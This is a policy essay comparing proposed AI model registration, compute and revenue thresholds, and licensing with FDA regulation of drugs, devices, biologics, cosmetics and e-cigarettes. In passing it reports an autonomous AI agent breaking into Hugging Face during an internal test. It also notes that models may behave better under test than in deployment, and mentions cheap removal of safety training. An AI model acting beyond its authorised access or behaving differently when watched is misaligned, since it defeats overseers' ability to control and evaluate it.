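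A regulator could confirm a model's identity, openness and functions from outside the company, and could rerun some of the tests. The figures for size, compute and data are precise, but checking them requires access to the weights or the developer's records. Developers close to a legal threshold would have the strongest reason to understate them. Architecture may be the weakest field. McKernon and colleagues expect regulators to have trouble verifying the descriptions, which gives developers an incentive to keep them vague.

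The registry entry for an open-weight model should stay active even after the developer marks the model as withdrawn, because other people will keep their copies. The entry should also record when the weights became public.

Both proposals would keep most of this information confidential. McKernon and colleagues worry about exposing trade secrets and test results that could show criminals how to misuse a model. They would not ask for data center locations, because a stolen list could help saboteurs find them. They cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which exposed 22.1 million records. But inspectors need addresses, which the regulator could keep in a separate, more secure file.

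McKernon and colleagues would keep the registry confidential, except that anyone could check whether a given model is registered. They also want developers to display an official symbol so customers can recognize registered models. Customers might mistake the symbol for approval, as some have with FDA registration.

Secrecy would also make errors harder to find. The Inspector General could check the drug directory because another organization kept its own list. An outside group such as Epoch AI, whose database of notable models McKernon and colleagues used to set their thresholds, could check an AI register the same way, but only if the register published each version's name, developer, release date and status, none of which would help a thief or a competitor.

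## Who must register: thresholds, exemptions and gaps

Identifiers for factories and models are only useful for companies that have to register. Lawmakers leave some companies out because registering every small or harmless one would overwhelm the regulator. They can exempt a type of business, set a minimum size, or make registration voluntary. Drug and cosmetics law has tried all three, and the worst failure involved a business that was still exempt after it had grown beyond what the exemption was meant to cover.

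### A pharmacy that made drugs like a factory

Pharmacists compound drugs, meaning they mix them to order, when no commercial product suits a patient. A child may need a liquid version of a drug sold only as a tablet. States license pharmacies, and Congress exempted them from federal drug registration if they make drugs only in the ordinary course of their retail business.

The New England Compounding Center (NECC), in Framingham, Massachusetts, had a state pharmacy license. It made methylprednisolone acetate, a steroid that doctors inject near the spine to relieve back pain, and shipped vials to clinics in 23 states. The FDA had sent the company a warning letter in 2006. NECC maintained that it was a pharmacy, and federal courts had disagreed with one another about which compounding rules the agency could enforce.

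Clinics began using the contaminated steroid on May 21, 2012, according to Live Science's *Meningitis Outbreak Grows to 169 Cases, 14 Deaths*. On September 18, doctors at Vanderbilt University in Nashville diagnosed fungal meningitis, a rare infection of the lining of the brain and spinal cord, in a previously healthy patient. They soon suspected a steroid injection, according to *An Ongoing Public Health Catastrophe* by the consumer group Public Citizen. Federal epidemiologists identified the source by the end of the month. About 14,000 people may have received the drug.

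The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) traced the infections to three contaminated lots. By October 2013, it had counted 751 cases and 64 deaths (CDC 2013). Two cases added later brought the total to 753. CDC reported that one of those two patients developed meningitis in November 2014, 26 months after the injection.

The FDA already knew NECC existed, but registration would have settled which rules applied to it. A registered manufacturer had to meet federal manufacturing standards and open its records to inspectors, whereas NECC could argue that it answered to the state pharmacy board. The exemption depended on what kind of business a company said it was, and it did not end automatically when a pharmacy started shipping thousands of vials.

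### Voluntary registration after 2013

Congress responded with the Drug Quality and Security Act, which President Obama signed on November 27, 2013. It created a new category, the outsourcing facility, for compounders that supply hospitals and clinics in bulk. Joining this category is voluntary, as a compounder "can become" an outsourcing facility, according to RXinsider's *Pharmacy500 503B Outsourcing Facilities Report 2025* (2025).

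A compounder that registers can sell drugs without a prescription for each patient. It can also copy an approved drug while that drug is on the FDA's shortage list. In return, it pays a yearly fee, follows federal manufacturing standards, accepts FDA inspections and reports its products twice a year. Pharmacies that stay out of the scheme have to compound for individual patients. They don't register with the FDA or report what they make, according to slides from FDA (2026).

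Few companies registered as outsourcing facilities. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) puts the number at about 40 in 2014 and 76 by 2019. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *What is a 503B outsourcing facility* counted 93 in July 2025, and the FDA expects 87 in fiscal year 2027, according to Lachman Consultants' *Outsourcing Facility Fee Rates for FY 2027* (2026). These figures do not show how many pharmacies should have registered, because the FDA has no list of ordinary compounders for comparison.

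An outsourcing facility may start shipping once it has registered and listed its drugs, before any FDA inspection. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, which opposes a larger role for these facilities, found that inspectors had cited problems at 53 of the 55 they had visited.

The 2013 law also left a version of the old gap. A pharmacy that ships in bulk without registering now clearly breaks the law, but it sends the FDA no reports that would reveal the violation. The agency would probably learn of it from a state board, a competitor or a sick patient.

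### Cosmetics before and after 2022

Cosmetics companies had even less reason to volunteer than outsourcing facilities, which at least gain access to hospital customers. From the 1970s, the FDA let cosmetics companies register their factories and file their ingredients voluntarily. Doing so gave them no new right to sell anything, and companies that didn't take part faced no penalty. FDA rules also barred companies from using a registration to suggest official approval.

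The Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 made registration and product listing compulsory. Facilities must renew every two years, and the FDA can suspend a registration if a facility's products are likely to cause serious harm. The agency closed the voluntary program in March 2023 and did not carry its entries over, so companies that had volunteered had to file again.

The US cosmetics law exempts companies from registration if their sales average less than $1 million a year, unless their products normally touch the membrane of the eye, are injected or swallowed, or are meant to change a person's appearance for more than 24 hours. Congress assumed that small companies usually do less harm and listed the riskier products for which it thought that assumption would fail. Most AI thresholds rely on the same assumption about size but have no list of exceptions.

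### What the AI thresholds measure

In California and New York, a frontier developer is one that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York originally defined large developers by compute and later adopted California's revenue test. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

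The revenue test is meant to spare small companies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) analyzed an amendment to the state's bill that set the threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups. The final law raised it to $500 million. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is.

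New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research and the Empire AI Consortium, a research computing project in the state. California has no such exemption. The difference matters little while hardly any university can pay for 10^26 operations, but it would matter more as computing gets cheaper.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under its AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities, its number of users and the quality of its training data. Of the enacted laws described here, only the EU's lets the regulator cover a dangerous model that took little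 compute to train.

Bills in Congress add spending to the mix. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, has three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the previous 36 months.
- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

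Each higher tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, and the highest also requires assessment by a licensed independent verification organization. These figures are from July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors, had put forward a revised version by December 4.

The spending test counts money even if the company doesn't record it as an immediate expense. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* expects this to catch laboratories with modest revenue and enormous budgets, and suggests Safe Superintelligence, a secretive company that investors had valued at $32 billion, as a possible example. But the July text requires a company to meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier unless regulators counted interest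 on its investors' money as revenue.

When a company's size is measured also matters, because AI companies can grow quickly. A company whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large under California's rule until January 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, the totals would be checked on the first day of every month.

The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced in July 2026, would have the Department of Homeland Security require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), it would apply if the computing used for training cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company offering the system had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. As chips improve, $100 million buys more operations, so the number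 needed to qualify would rise. A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations has the opposite problem, since more companies will be able to afford that much computing.

Revenue from a particular system is an odd test for a new model, which has no revenue from the previous year. Unless officials treat it as a continuation of its predecessor, the most capable model on the market could go uncovered for its first months. The bill would also exclude unreleased models. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would have covered it.

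The proposals also differ in who may change the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, even though it tells them to aim to cover every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to lower the thresholds itself. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

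### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is a poor trigger and getting worse. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach it to work through a problem before answering. It beat other leading models in mathematics and coding, and it improved when it had more computing power for each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models in those subjects and almost certainly took far less than 10^26 operations to train.

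Training compute is also hard to define. Officials would have to decide whether to count the computing wasted when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, the computing used to generate artificial training data, and any computing a model uses to keep learning while customers use it. If states made these decisions differently, a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another, and developers near the threshold would have a reason to choose whichever method gave the lower number.

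Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that basing coverage on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. They would rather base it on a company's size. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Including planned spending removes the delay in California's revenue test. Spending is also easier for officials to understand than training methods, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of their models.

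Their stronger argument concerns risks that do not belong to any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might use a covered model together with a weaker one that has more knowledge of dangerous germs. A rule applied to one model at a time would miss all of these risks, and would also miss a company that runs hundreds of small models as a team.

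Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where regulators supervise the institution because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. They overstate the contrast with drugs, which they describe as regulated product by product. In the United States, the FDA registers drug establishments as well as approving drugs, and the heparin deaths followed from a company's choice of supplier years after its drug had won approval. Regulating both the company and its products would be closer to what the FDA does.

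They also consider the objection that a developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries so that none reaches the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already deal with this by looking at who controls the companies, and that with so few firms at the frontier any such attempt would be obvious. The law still needs to define affiliates carefully. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines them as companies linked "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is presumably a drafting mistake.

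The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below any spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules. They admit they have no very good answer for smaller developers. They would favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if many small companies could build models with dangerous abilities, and they doubt that restrictions on possessing models would work without close international cooperation.

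The sample spending trigger has a related weakness because spending, like compute, is a proxy for ability. A company that discovers a cheaper way to train gets the same ability for less money. However, a large developer cannot escape the rules by making one efficient model, because its total budget will still be far above the threshold.

The laws passed so far cover developers that train a large model, but many of the duties then apply to the whole company, including the duty to protect unreleased weights. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed framework would instead cover AI companies. Those worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their charters, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework does not define an AI company, so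 a supermarket with a large software team might qualify.

### When a modified model has a new owner

Drug law sets no minimum threshold for registration, and even a company that only repacks another firm's tablets must register. If AI law did the same, every business that fine-tuned a chatbot on its own documents would have to register.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For example, if the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a company that fine-tunes it becomes a provider if it uses more than 10^25. The new provider's duties cover only its own changes. If a company can't find out how much compute trained the original, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

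The one-third rule keeps ordinary fine-tuning off the regulator's desk, but it also misses cheap removals of safety training like BadLlama.

In the United States, New York counts the operations used in later modifications as well as in the original training run, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then applies 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Without this rule, a developer could stop just short of the threshold, declare the model finished and continue training it under another name.

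The rule is less clear when a company modifies a model developed by an unrelated company. A bank might download an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spend $1,000 fine-tuning it. The resulting model counts as a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act, because its total includes the original run. But the bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained such a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, which suggests that only the bank's own compute should count. On that reading, the bank is exempt. The laboratory that published the weights remains covered, although it has no control over what the bank does with them. Regulators should state in writing whose compute counts, so that companies do not have to guess.

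### Three developers, one set of rules

Three invented developers show how the tests work together. Tern, which has offices in London and Dublin, is now one of the largest in the world. Pell is a Texas start-up that trained a small but very capable model cheaply, partly on the outputs of larger ones. Oriel, in Singapore, publishes its model weights for anyone to download. All three have customers in the United States and Europe.

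| | Tern | Pell | Oriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations to train its best model | 5 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Cost of that computing | $2.5 billion | $4 million | $150 million |
| Revenue last year | $20 billion | $30 million | $300 million |
| Revenue from the best model last year | $9 billion | $25 million | $80 million |
| Revenue over 36 months | $35 billion | $40 million | $450 million |
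| AI spending last year | $15 billion | $60 million | $600 million |
| AI spending over 36 months | $30 billion | $100 million | $1.4 billion |
| Company value | $500 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion |

The next table applies each rule to these figures, assuming that Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule counts only last year's spending and that Jayapal's framework would treat all three as AI companies.

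| Rule | Tern | Pell | Oriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, frontier developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| California and New York, large frontier developer | Yes | No | No |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | Yes | No, but the Commission could designate it | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Very large tier | No | Large tier |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | No | No |
| Sample rule, $1 billion in yearly spending | Yes | No | No |
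| Charter framework, approval by Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every rule covers Tern, which officials would have had no trouble finding. The rules differ most on Oriel. It easily exceeds the compute thresholds, but its revenue is small because people can run its best model without paying. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how widely people use an open-weight developer's model. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt Oriel because of its small revenue, though a shutdown order could not reach copies that users had already downloaded in any case. New York's law would apply only if someone developed, deployed or operated the model at least partly in the state, while California's has no explicit limit of that kind.

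Pell is the hard case because it falls below every compute, revenue and spending threshold, yet its model could still be good at finding security holes. Jayapal's framework would cover Pell because investors have noticed how good the model is, but a company that had not raised money at a high valuation would need only the new authority's approval. The Commission could designate Pell's model if someone first gave it evidence of what the model can do.

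One possible fix, based on the cosmetics law, is to exempt small developers unless their models have certain risky abilities, such as hacking or designing dangerous germs. Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning applies here, because Pell could stay exempt by never running the tests. The exception would work better if a government laboratory did the testing and Pell had to file only its name, a contact and the model's release date. Filing would take Pell's staff about an hour, and it is far less than any of these laws requires of Tern.

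## Licensing: what a power to refuse adds

Getting a license would take Pell far more than an hour, because the company would have to gather evidence at its own expense and persuade an official before it could sell anything. American drug companies have worked under this kind of rule since 1938, long enough for economists, doctors and auditors to measure the effects of giving a regulator the power to refuse.

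### Experiments plus a veto

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's control of drugs, studies approval regulation, the strictest form of licensing. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define it as regulation in which a firm must run tests before it can take a further step, such as putting a product on sale, and the regulator uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

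A government can require test results without having the power to refuse permission, or the reverse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, made developers report certain test results but gave officials no power to block a model. A city that caps its taxi licenses can refuse a driver one without requiring any tests.

A regulator with a veto can dictate how firms run their trials, because a badly run trial will not win approval. Firms also test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the firm's own managers do. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost comes from these experiments, before any official decision. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a rich company has reason to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge its next application.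 The same incentive would probably work on Tern, which releases models regularly, but it would do little to restrain a company that planned to publish one open-weight model and never apply again.

### From clinical trials to "substantially equivalent"

A new drug takes the longest route. The company tests it on animals and then needs FDA clearance to test it on people. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA sees the results at roughly the same time as the company, and since 1962 it has been able to stop a trial or order changes. The company then submits its trial results and manufacturing data to the FDA.

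The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and Class III is the highest. The stricter route to market is premarket approval, which resembles drug approval. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* describes the lighter route, 510(k) notification, as faster and generally not requiring clinical trials.

| Route | What the company must show | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New drug approval | The drug is safe and does what the company claims | Animal tests, then three phases of human trials |
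| Device premarket approval | The device is safe and effective for its intended use | Scientific evidence, including clinical trials |
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Comparison with the older device, usually without clinical trials |

Far more devices take the lighter 510(k) route. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of research on American and European device rules, gives GAO's counts for 2003 to 2007. The FDA reviewed 13,199 submissions for Class I and II devices under 510(k) and cleared 90 percent of them. Over the same period it reviewed 217 original applications for premarket approval and approved 78 percent. It also cleared 228 Class III devices through 510(k). GAO concluded that the FDA should either move such devices to a lower class or require them to go through full approval.

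In 2011 Zuckerman and colleagues studied 113 device recalls from 2005 to 2009 to find out which route had let dangerous devices through. The FDA had put all of these recalls in its most serious category, where a device has a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death. Eighty of the devices, or 71 percent, had come through the 510(k) route, and 13 of those 80 were Class III. The team suggested that full review might have exposed some of the faults sooner, but acknowledged that the trials might have been too small to show them.

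The 71 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many devices took each route. If GAO's counts are a fair guide, 510(k) devices outnumbered the others by about sixty to one, so they would account for most recalls even if each one were safer. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, took account of this by following 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. Most of the recalled devices, 97 percent, had again come through the 510(k) route. But at any given time a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to face a recall as a 510(k) device, and 7.3 times as likely to face a high-risk one.

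Strict review probably didn't make those devices worse, since the FDA reserves premarket approval for the devices that can do the most damage when they fail. To measure the effect of review, researchers would have to compare similar devices that took different routes, and Zuckerman's 13 Class III devices are too few for that. The absolute risk on the lighter route looks modest. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* that companies had recalled 197 of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared by 510(k), or 6.2 percent, and only 11 of these recalls were in the most serious category.

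Clearance by similarity is an obvious option for Tern's model updates, because each update would be out of date before full trials finished. It would work only if a model that resembles its predecessor in tests also resembles it in the ways that matter for safety. A reviewer can check that for an artificial knee, because it has one purpose and few ways to fail.

### The disasters behind the laws

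In the United States, the power to refuse a license began with a case of contaminated medicine. In 1901 the St. Louis health department made its own diphtheria antitoxin from horse blood, with a part-time bacteriologist and a janitor. One of its horses developed tetanus a few days after staff had bled it. The staff put an earlier date on the serum and sent it out without the usual test on guinea pigs. Thirteen children died, according to FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002). Diphtheria deaths in Chicago rose by a third that November because parents refused the antitoxin.

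The larger manufacturers wanted the licensing law that Congress passed the next year because they feared that city and state health departments would respond to the deaths by taking over production. One of them, Parke-Davis, wrote to the Public Health Service that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us." In the first round, officials inspected ten plants and recommended licenses for six. Two of the four that failed corrected their faults and got a second visit, and several other firms closed rather than face inspection. Within about a year, the power to refuse licenses had removed weak producers from the market, which also reduced competition for the companies that had asked for the law.

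Ordinary drugs had no such check, because the 1906 drug law let officials act against a product only once it was on sale. In 1937 an American company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without testing its safety, and many patients died. BioPharm International's *Regulatory Beat* (2006) dates the FDA's first real power over unsafe products to the outcry that followed. The 1938 law let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not reject its safety evidence within 180 days. A safety test in animals would probably have exposed the solvent, so this is the clearest case of a disaster that even a light form of approval could have prevented.

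Thalidomide is a weaker case for a power to refuse than its fame suggests. Doctors in Europe prescribed it as a sedative, and women who took it in pregnancy gave birth to babies with severe deformities. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market under the 1938 law. The Cato Institute (2024), which favors lighter regulation, points out that the FDA was still reviewing the application, and had not rejected it, when the news came from Europe. The agency might well have approved the drug. Two drug researchers quoted by the institute argue that even the stricter law of 1962 would not have stopped thalidomide, because the outcome depended on which strain of rodent the company tested.

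On that account, the FDA's delay protected Americans because patients elsewhere took the drug first. A regulator reviewing an AI model could not count on a warning from abroad if the developer released it everywhere on the same day. Some Americans were still exposed to thalidomide because its manufacturer had given it to doctors for loosely supervised experiments. The 1962 law put such trials under the FDA's control. It also ended the 180-day default, so the FDA must now approve a drug before anyone can sell it.

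### One license for the plant, another for the product

Under the system that grew out of the 1902 law, a manufacturer needed an establishment license for the plant and a product license for each biologic. BioPharm International sums up the industry's explanation with the motto "the process is the product." A chemist can check an aspirin tablet for its active ingredient and common impurities, but an animal serum contains so many substances that no test of the finished vial could prove it clean. Officials therefore had to examine how the company made it.

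The 1955 polio vaccine shows that a well-tested product can still cause harm if a manufacturer makes it badly. Jonas Salk's vaccine had passed the largest trial in medical history, with 1.8 million children. Then more than 260 people caught polio from vaccine made by one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, because two of its batches contained live virus. The Surgeon General recommended stopping all polio vaccination until officials had inspected every plant and reviewed the safety tests.

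By the 1990s, companies were making some biologics with genetic engineering, and laboratories could analyze them far more precisely. FDA's *Elimination of Establishment License Application* (1996) dropped the separate plant license for four groups of products, including monoclonal antibodies given to patients, because tests of the finished product had become good enough. The agency first tried to define the eligible group as "well-characterized" products, but it could not make the term clear enough for companies to know whether they qualified, so it listed the four groups instead.

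Vaccines and blood products still needed both licenses for the time being. The FDA was stricter about vaccines because healthy people take them. It doubted that a test of the final blood product would detect every infectious agent, and it still wanted detailed information about each plant.

Congress then extended the single license to all biologics in 1997, mostly to reduce paperwork, and the FDA's *Biological Products Regulated Under Section 351 of the Public Health Service Act* (1999) put the change into effect. Before the reform, a blood bank that wanted to change how it irradiated four products at three sites had to file twelve supplements, one for each product at each site, and after it, only one. A biologics license still depends on proof that the facility meets standards, but inspectors now review much of that evidence on site before approval. For products such as blood, the FDA can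 also license only the sites that comply.

This history bears on whether to license an AI developer or an AI model. A developer's license would resemble the plant license and cover training practices, security and staff, while a model license would cover one product. The FDA first dropped the plant license for products it could judge from the finished article. If tests of a finished model can't reliably reveal its dangers, the model is more like blood than a monoclonal antibody, and a regulator would have reason to examine the developer as well. A single license could cover Tern's models and the facilities behind them, and Tern could then file one change when it altered the safety training of four models.

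The 1996 reform also let a single applicant take responsibility for all its contract plants. Previously, every contract plant that did a significant share of the manufacturing needed its own license. Smith's proposal to license data centers separately from developers follows the older arrangement. Under the newer one, Tern would be responsible for the computers it rents in Iowa, and the cloud company would still have to meet general standards. That is simpler, but it works only if Tern can learn enough about the cloud company's security to vouch for it.

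### Drugs that never arrived

A regulator also does harm when it refuses or delays a good product, but this harm is hard to see because nobody can name the patients a missing drug would have saved. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known attempt to measure this harm for the 1962 law.

The economist Peltzman first estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman modeled the number of new drugs in a year as n = k(N* − N), where N is the number already developed, N* is the number that companies want to have available, and k is the share of the gap that they close in a year. N* rises with sales of prescriptions and spending on doctors. Peltzman estimated from 1948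 to 1962 data that k was about two-thirds. Extended past 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 to the law.

Peltzman estimated what patients lost when effective drugs never appeared and subtracted the money they saved by not buying useless ones. The losses were much larger, and the net effect was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases. Sales might be a poor guide to a drug's value if, as the law's supporters believed, advertising misled doctors, so Peltzman repeated the calculation with expert ratings of the drugs. He reached the same conclusion.

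The prediction of 41 drugs a year is the weakest part of the estimate. It rests on only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model attributes that fall to temporary market conditions and predicts a recovery, which might never have come if the industry was running out of easy discoveries. Peltzman checked the result against Britain, which did not have the 1962 law. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. American output therefore fell to 46 percent of what the British trend implied, compared with 34 percent in Peltzman's model. Peltzman thought this comparison understated the damage, because British firms also sold in the United States and would have abandoned some drugs too. Both estimates show a large loss, but the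 British figures suggest that the model exaggerates it.

The "tax" also leaves out safety, which Peltzman treated in a separate study. It measures the effect of requiring proof that a drug works and doesn't count any injuries the law prevented. A 1977 Cato Institute essay says policy experts gave such studies an "exceedingly chilly" reception, but later research supported part of the finding. According to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, from a website critical of the FDA, the economist Wiggins used a longer run of data in 1981 and also found that regulation raised costs and reduced the number of new drugs.

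Congress has since tried to speed up reviews, partly by charging companies fees that pay for more FDA staff. *Peltzman Revisited* examines what followed the 2017 renewal of the fee program for generic drugs (cheaper copies of drugs whose patents have expired), when the FDA also lowered barriers to new manufacturers. More firms entered the market and prices fell. The paper's model suggests that easier entry discouraged some research on new drugs, but that patients gained more from lower prices than they lost. Because the renewal came with other changes, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the fees. The paper also estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits.

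Faster approval also leaves more questions for later. In some fields the FDA now accepts early signs, such as a shrinking tumor, in place of proof that patients live longer, and companies promise further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments five years later.

### Twenty-six million applications

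Since 2009, American law has required a company to get an FDA marketing order before it sells a new tobacco product. The FDA grants the order only if the product is "appropriate for the protection of public health," taking into account the chance that it will attract young people. The e-cigarette market grew before the FDA enforced this rule, so the agency had to review products that were already on sale.

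The FDA received applications for about 26.6 million products between October 2019 and September 2024, according to its *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases* (2026), whose figures are accurate to within about 10 percent. Nearly all were for e-cigarettes, and a single company's submission covered more than 17 million. The FDA turned away about 19.6 million after a first check for missing forms and similar faults, and another 5.2 million because they lacked enough information for a scientific review. It denied 1.3 million more and authorized 34 e-cigarette products in those five years.

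Unauthorized e-cigarettes stayed on sale despite all this. In *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025*, Schoute, Kittle and colleagues (2026) compared store scanner data with the FDA's list and found 4,421 unauthorized products, which made up 69.4 percent of sales by value. Some legal products may have gone unrecognized because companies can change their labels. But the data excluded vape shops and websites, where the illegal share may be higher.

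Enforcement was small relative to the market. GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026) counted 88 actions by the Justice Department over four fiscal years, 50 of which only added a seller to a list of online sellers that break the rules. Federal agents also seized 3 million e-cigarettes in one operation in 2024. Many of the unauthorized products come from China, often through small importers. Drugs have gatekeepers besides the FDA, since a patient usually needs a prescription and an insurer that will pay, whereas a person buying a vape needs neither.

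In May 2026 the FDA authorized the first fruit-flavored e-cigarettes, bringing the number of legal products to 45, according to HealthDay's *FDA Authorizes Fruit-Flavored Vapes for Adults* (2026). Three days later it said it would generally not enforce the rules against certain products whose applications had passed the two early checks, though these products remain illegal (National Law Review, *FDA’s New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance*, 2026). Some enforcement officials learned of this policy only the night before, according to Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Industry lobbyists had complained about the FDA's commissioner for months, and big tobacco companies had given millions to political groups that support the president. Tobacco Law Blog reports that advocacy groups are challenging the guidance in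 court.

A former FDA tobacco director told the Associated Press that the new policy would favor large companies, because few small ones can afford the necessary studies. AI licensing could have the same effect. Applications for modified copies of open-weight models could also overwhelm a licensing agency as easily as a register, while people who never applied kept distributing their copies. Requiring licenses only from a few large developers would prevent the overload but would not cover the modified copies.

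### Where frontier AI fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell ask which features of the drug industry let approval regulation work, and whether frontier AI shares them. A drug's molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so thousands of patients' experiences add up to evidence about one product. AI models keep changing after release, so officials would have to decide which changes needed a new approval and whether an incident with one version was evidence about the others.

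Deciding when the regulator should step in is also harder, because a stolen model can do harm before its developer releases it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, some later modifications or data centers.

Officials would know the leading developers by name, but they know less about how these companies work than they do about banks or drug makers. Those industries have been regulated for a long time and, as a result, have compliance departments that keep records and answer officials' questions. Firms that build products on someone else's model pose another problem, because they may remove safeguards or add their own but often lack the developer's expertise and private information about the model.

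Carpenter and Ezell count testing as one of the two greatest obstacles to licensing. Drug reviewers know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each occurs from large numbers of patients. For some AI risks, experts can describe the event but can't estimate its probability. Other harms may not have occurred to anyone. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, resembles the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, stress tests did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better under test than in use. Carpenter and Ezell see promise in research on how models work internally, and they warn officials against imposing the harshest rule merely because someone can imagine a catastrophe.

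The other major obstacle is enforcement. The United States had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks send regulators hundreds of figures every quarter. AI developers faced nothing comparable when Carpenter and Ezell wrote, and many were reluctant to share information about their models. Regulators could use computing bills to find undeclared training runs, but this would work less well if training became cheaper. A developer could also move to a country with looser rules. This would be a bigger problem for AI than for drugs, because the harm from a dangerous model could spread across borders.

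Carpenter and Ezell would still keep approval as a possible later stage, using lighter rules first to find out what it would need. Officials could learn from registration and reporting how to define a model and which firms to watch, and from incident reports which harms are worth testing for. Shared testing standards could make results comparable. Drug regulation developed in this order and took decades to reach full approval. Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that countries must compete to have the weakest rules, since European drug regulation became stricter over time and moved toward the American model.

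*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval for frontier AI, but it too lists measures that governments should pursue first. It notes that the FDA had authorized more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024. Those devices have narrow medical uses, so a reviewer can define a good result.

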